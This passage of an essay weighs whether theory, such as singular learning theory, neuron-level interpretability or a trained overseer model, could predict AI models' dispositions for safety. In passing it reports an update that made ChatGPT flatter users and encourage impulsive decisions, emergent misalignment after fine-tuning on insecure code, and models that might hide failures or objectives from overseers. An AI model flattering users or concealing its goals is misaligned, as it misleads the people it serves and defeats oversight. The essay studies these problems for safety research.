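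The story supports the other side almost as well, because the valves and the tests came before the theory. They worked partly because everyone knew that pressure was the danger. An engineer could test a boiler at twice its working pressure and be fairly sure that it would hold at the normal one. Nobody knows the equivalent of pressure for honesty, so nobody can test a model at twice the normal load. Simon and colleagues similarly write that it is hard to regulate a technology we can't clearly describe, and that a theory could identify the variables that matter.

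The theory that Simon and colleagues expect would mostly describe coarse averages, such as the loss. Such an average can fail to show that a model has a dangerous disposition, just as it fails to show whether the model can do long division. Simon and colleagues expect theory to help safety in part indirectly, by giving interpretability better foundations.

Hoogland's own candidate, singular learning theory, is more directly about which solution a network learns. It treats training as an idealised process that weighs fit against complexity. For n training examples, a region of weights is favoured if it has a low value of

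n × loss + λ ln n

Here λ, the learning coefficient, is lower for solutions whose weights can change in more ways without raising the loss. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the totals are about 1,092 for the simple solution and 1,361 for the complicated one, so the simple solution is favoured. The complicated one is favoured with 100,000 examples, when the totals are about 10,115 and 9,576. A model could therefore switch from one way of solving a task to another as data accumulates, with only a slight change in loss.

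Hoogland also wants to use the theory to calculate how a behaviour changes when one kind of training data becomes slightly more common. The eventual aim, which he calls patterning, is to choose data that produce the values a developer wants. Such a theory might have made emergent misalignment predictable, but the calculation is most reliable for small changes in the data, and fine-tuning only on insecure code is a large one.

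*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts that the predictions of singular learning theory are exact for a fixed network as the data grow without limit. But real networks have so many weights that the data needed could be exponentially large. The theory also requires some directions in the loss landscape to be exactly flat, but in practice they may be only nearly flat. The essay praises the experiments done under the theory's name, and argues that most of them don't depend on it.

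The main alternative to theory is to test a model, release it, watch for failures and repair them. This works well when failures are visible and reversible. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* stresses that OpenAI's tests before release had missed the problem and that users' reports revealed it. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this point because it sells interpretability tools. OpenAI then fixed the problem by withdrawing the update. This approach would be far less reassuring if a model hid its failures or if its first serious failure could not be undone.

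A good theory of training might still not be enough to control a model's behaviour. New roads built to relieve congestion can attract enough drivers to fill them, even though planners understand roads well. Users also adapt to deployed models, and some try to get around the safeguards, which a theory of the network alone would not cover. However, people can learn more from repeated attempts to control a system than from a single one, and they manage traffic and economies tolerably well without being able to predict them in detail.

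*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a way to predict a model's dispositions without a human theory. Researchers would train one AI model, the overseer, on many varied experiments on another model, then ask it questions such as whether the other model has a hidden objective. The training could include many oversight tasks with answers that researchers can verify. Like scaling laws, the overseer would give predictions without explaining them. The method is weakest on the questions that matter most, such as those about hidden objectives, because the true answers are usually unknown. The overseer could be wrong about these even if it is accurate on every case that people can check.

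More hopefully, people may be able to understand networks by examining their neurons directly. Many researchers thought this impractical because of superposition, in which a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped develop methods for studying individual neurons, disputed this in a 2026 essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, he re-examined a neuron that responded to both cars and cats in an old image network. He now thinks it detects a V shape found in both.

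The essay also covers a modern language model, Qwen3-32B. According to a summary by Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, Cammarata found that about 90% of the neurons he examined had one main function and only 2–4% looked like arbitrary mixtures. When he restricted layers to very few neurons, the neurons stayed interpretable instead of taking on unrelated concepts. Africa calls the claim a working hypothesis.

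*Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, since a network may be understandable even if researchers don't yet understand most of it.

Knowing what each neuron does would also not be enough to predict what the whole model will do, just as a list of employees and their duties doesn't show whether a company is honest. The hypothesis would be much more useful to a developer if someone could examine a model's neurons and predict, before fine-tuning it on insecure code, how often it will give misaligned answers afterwards.
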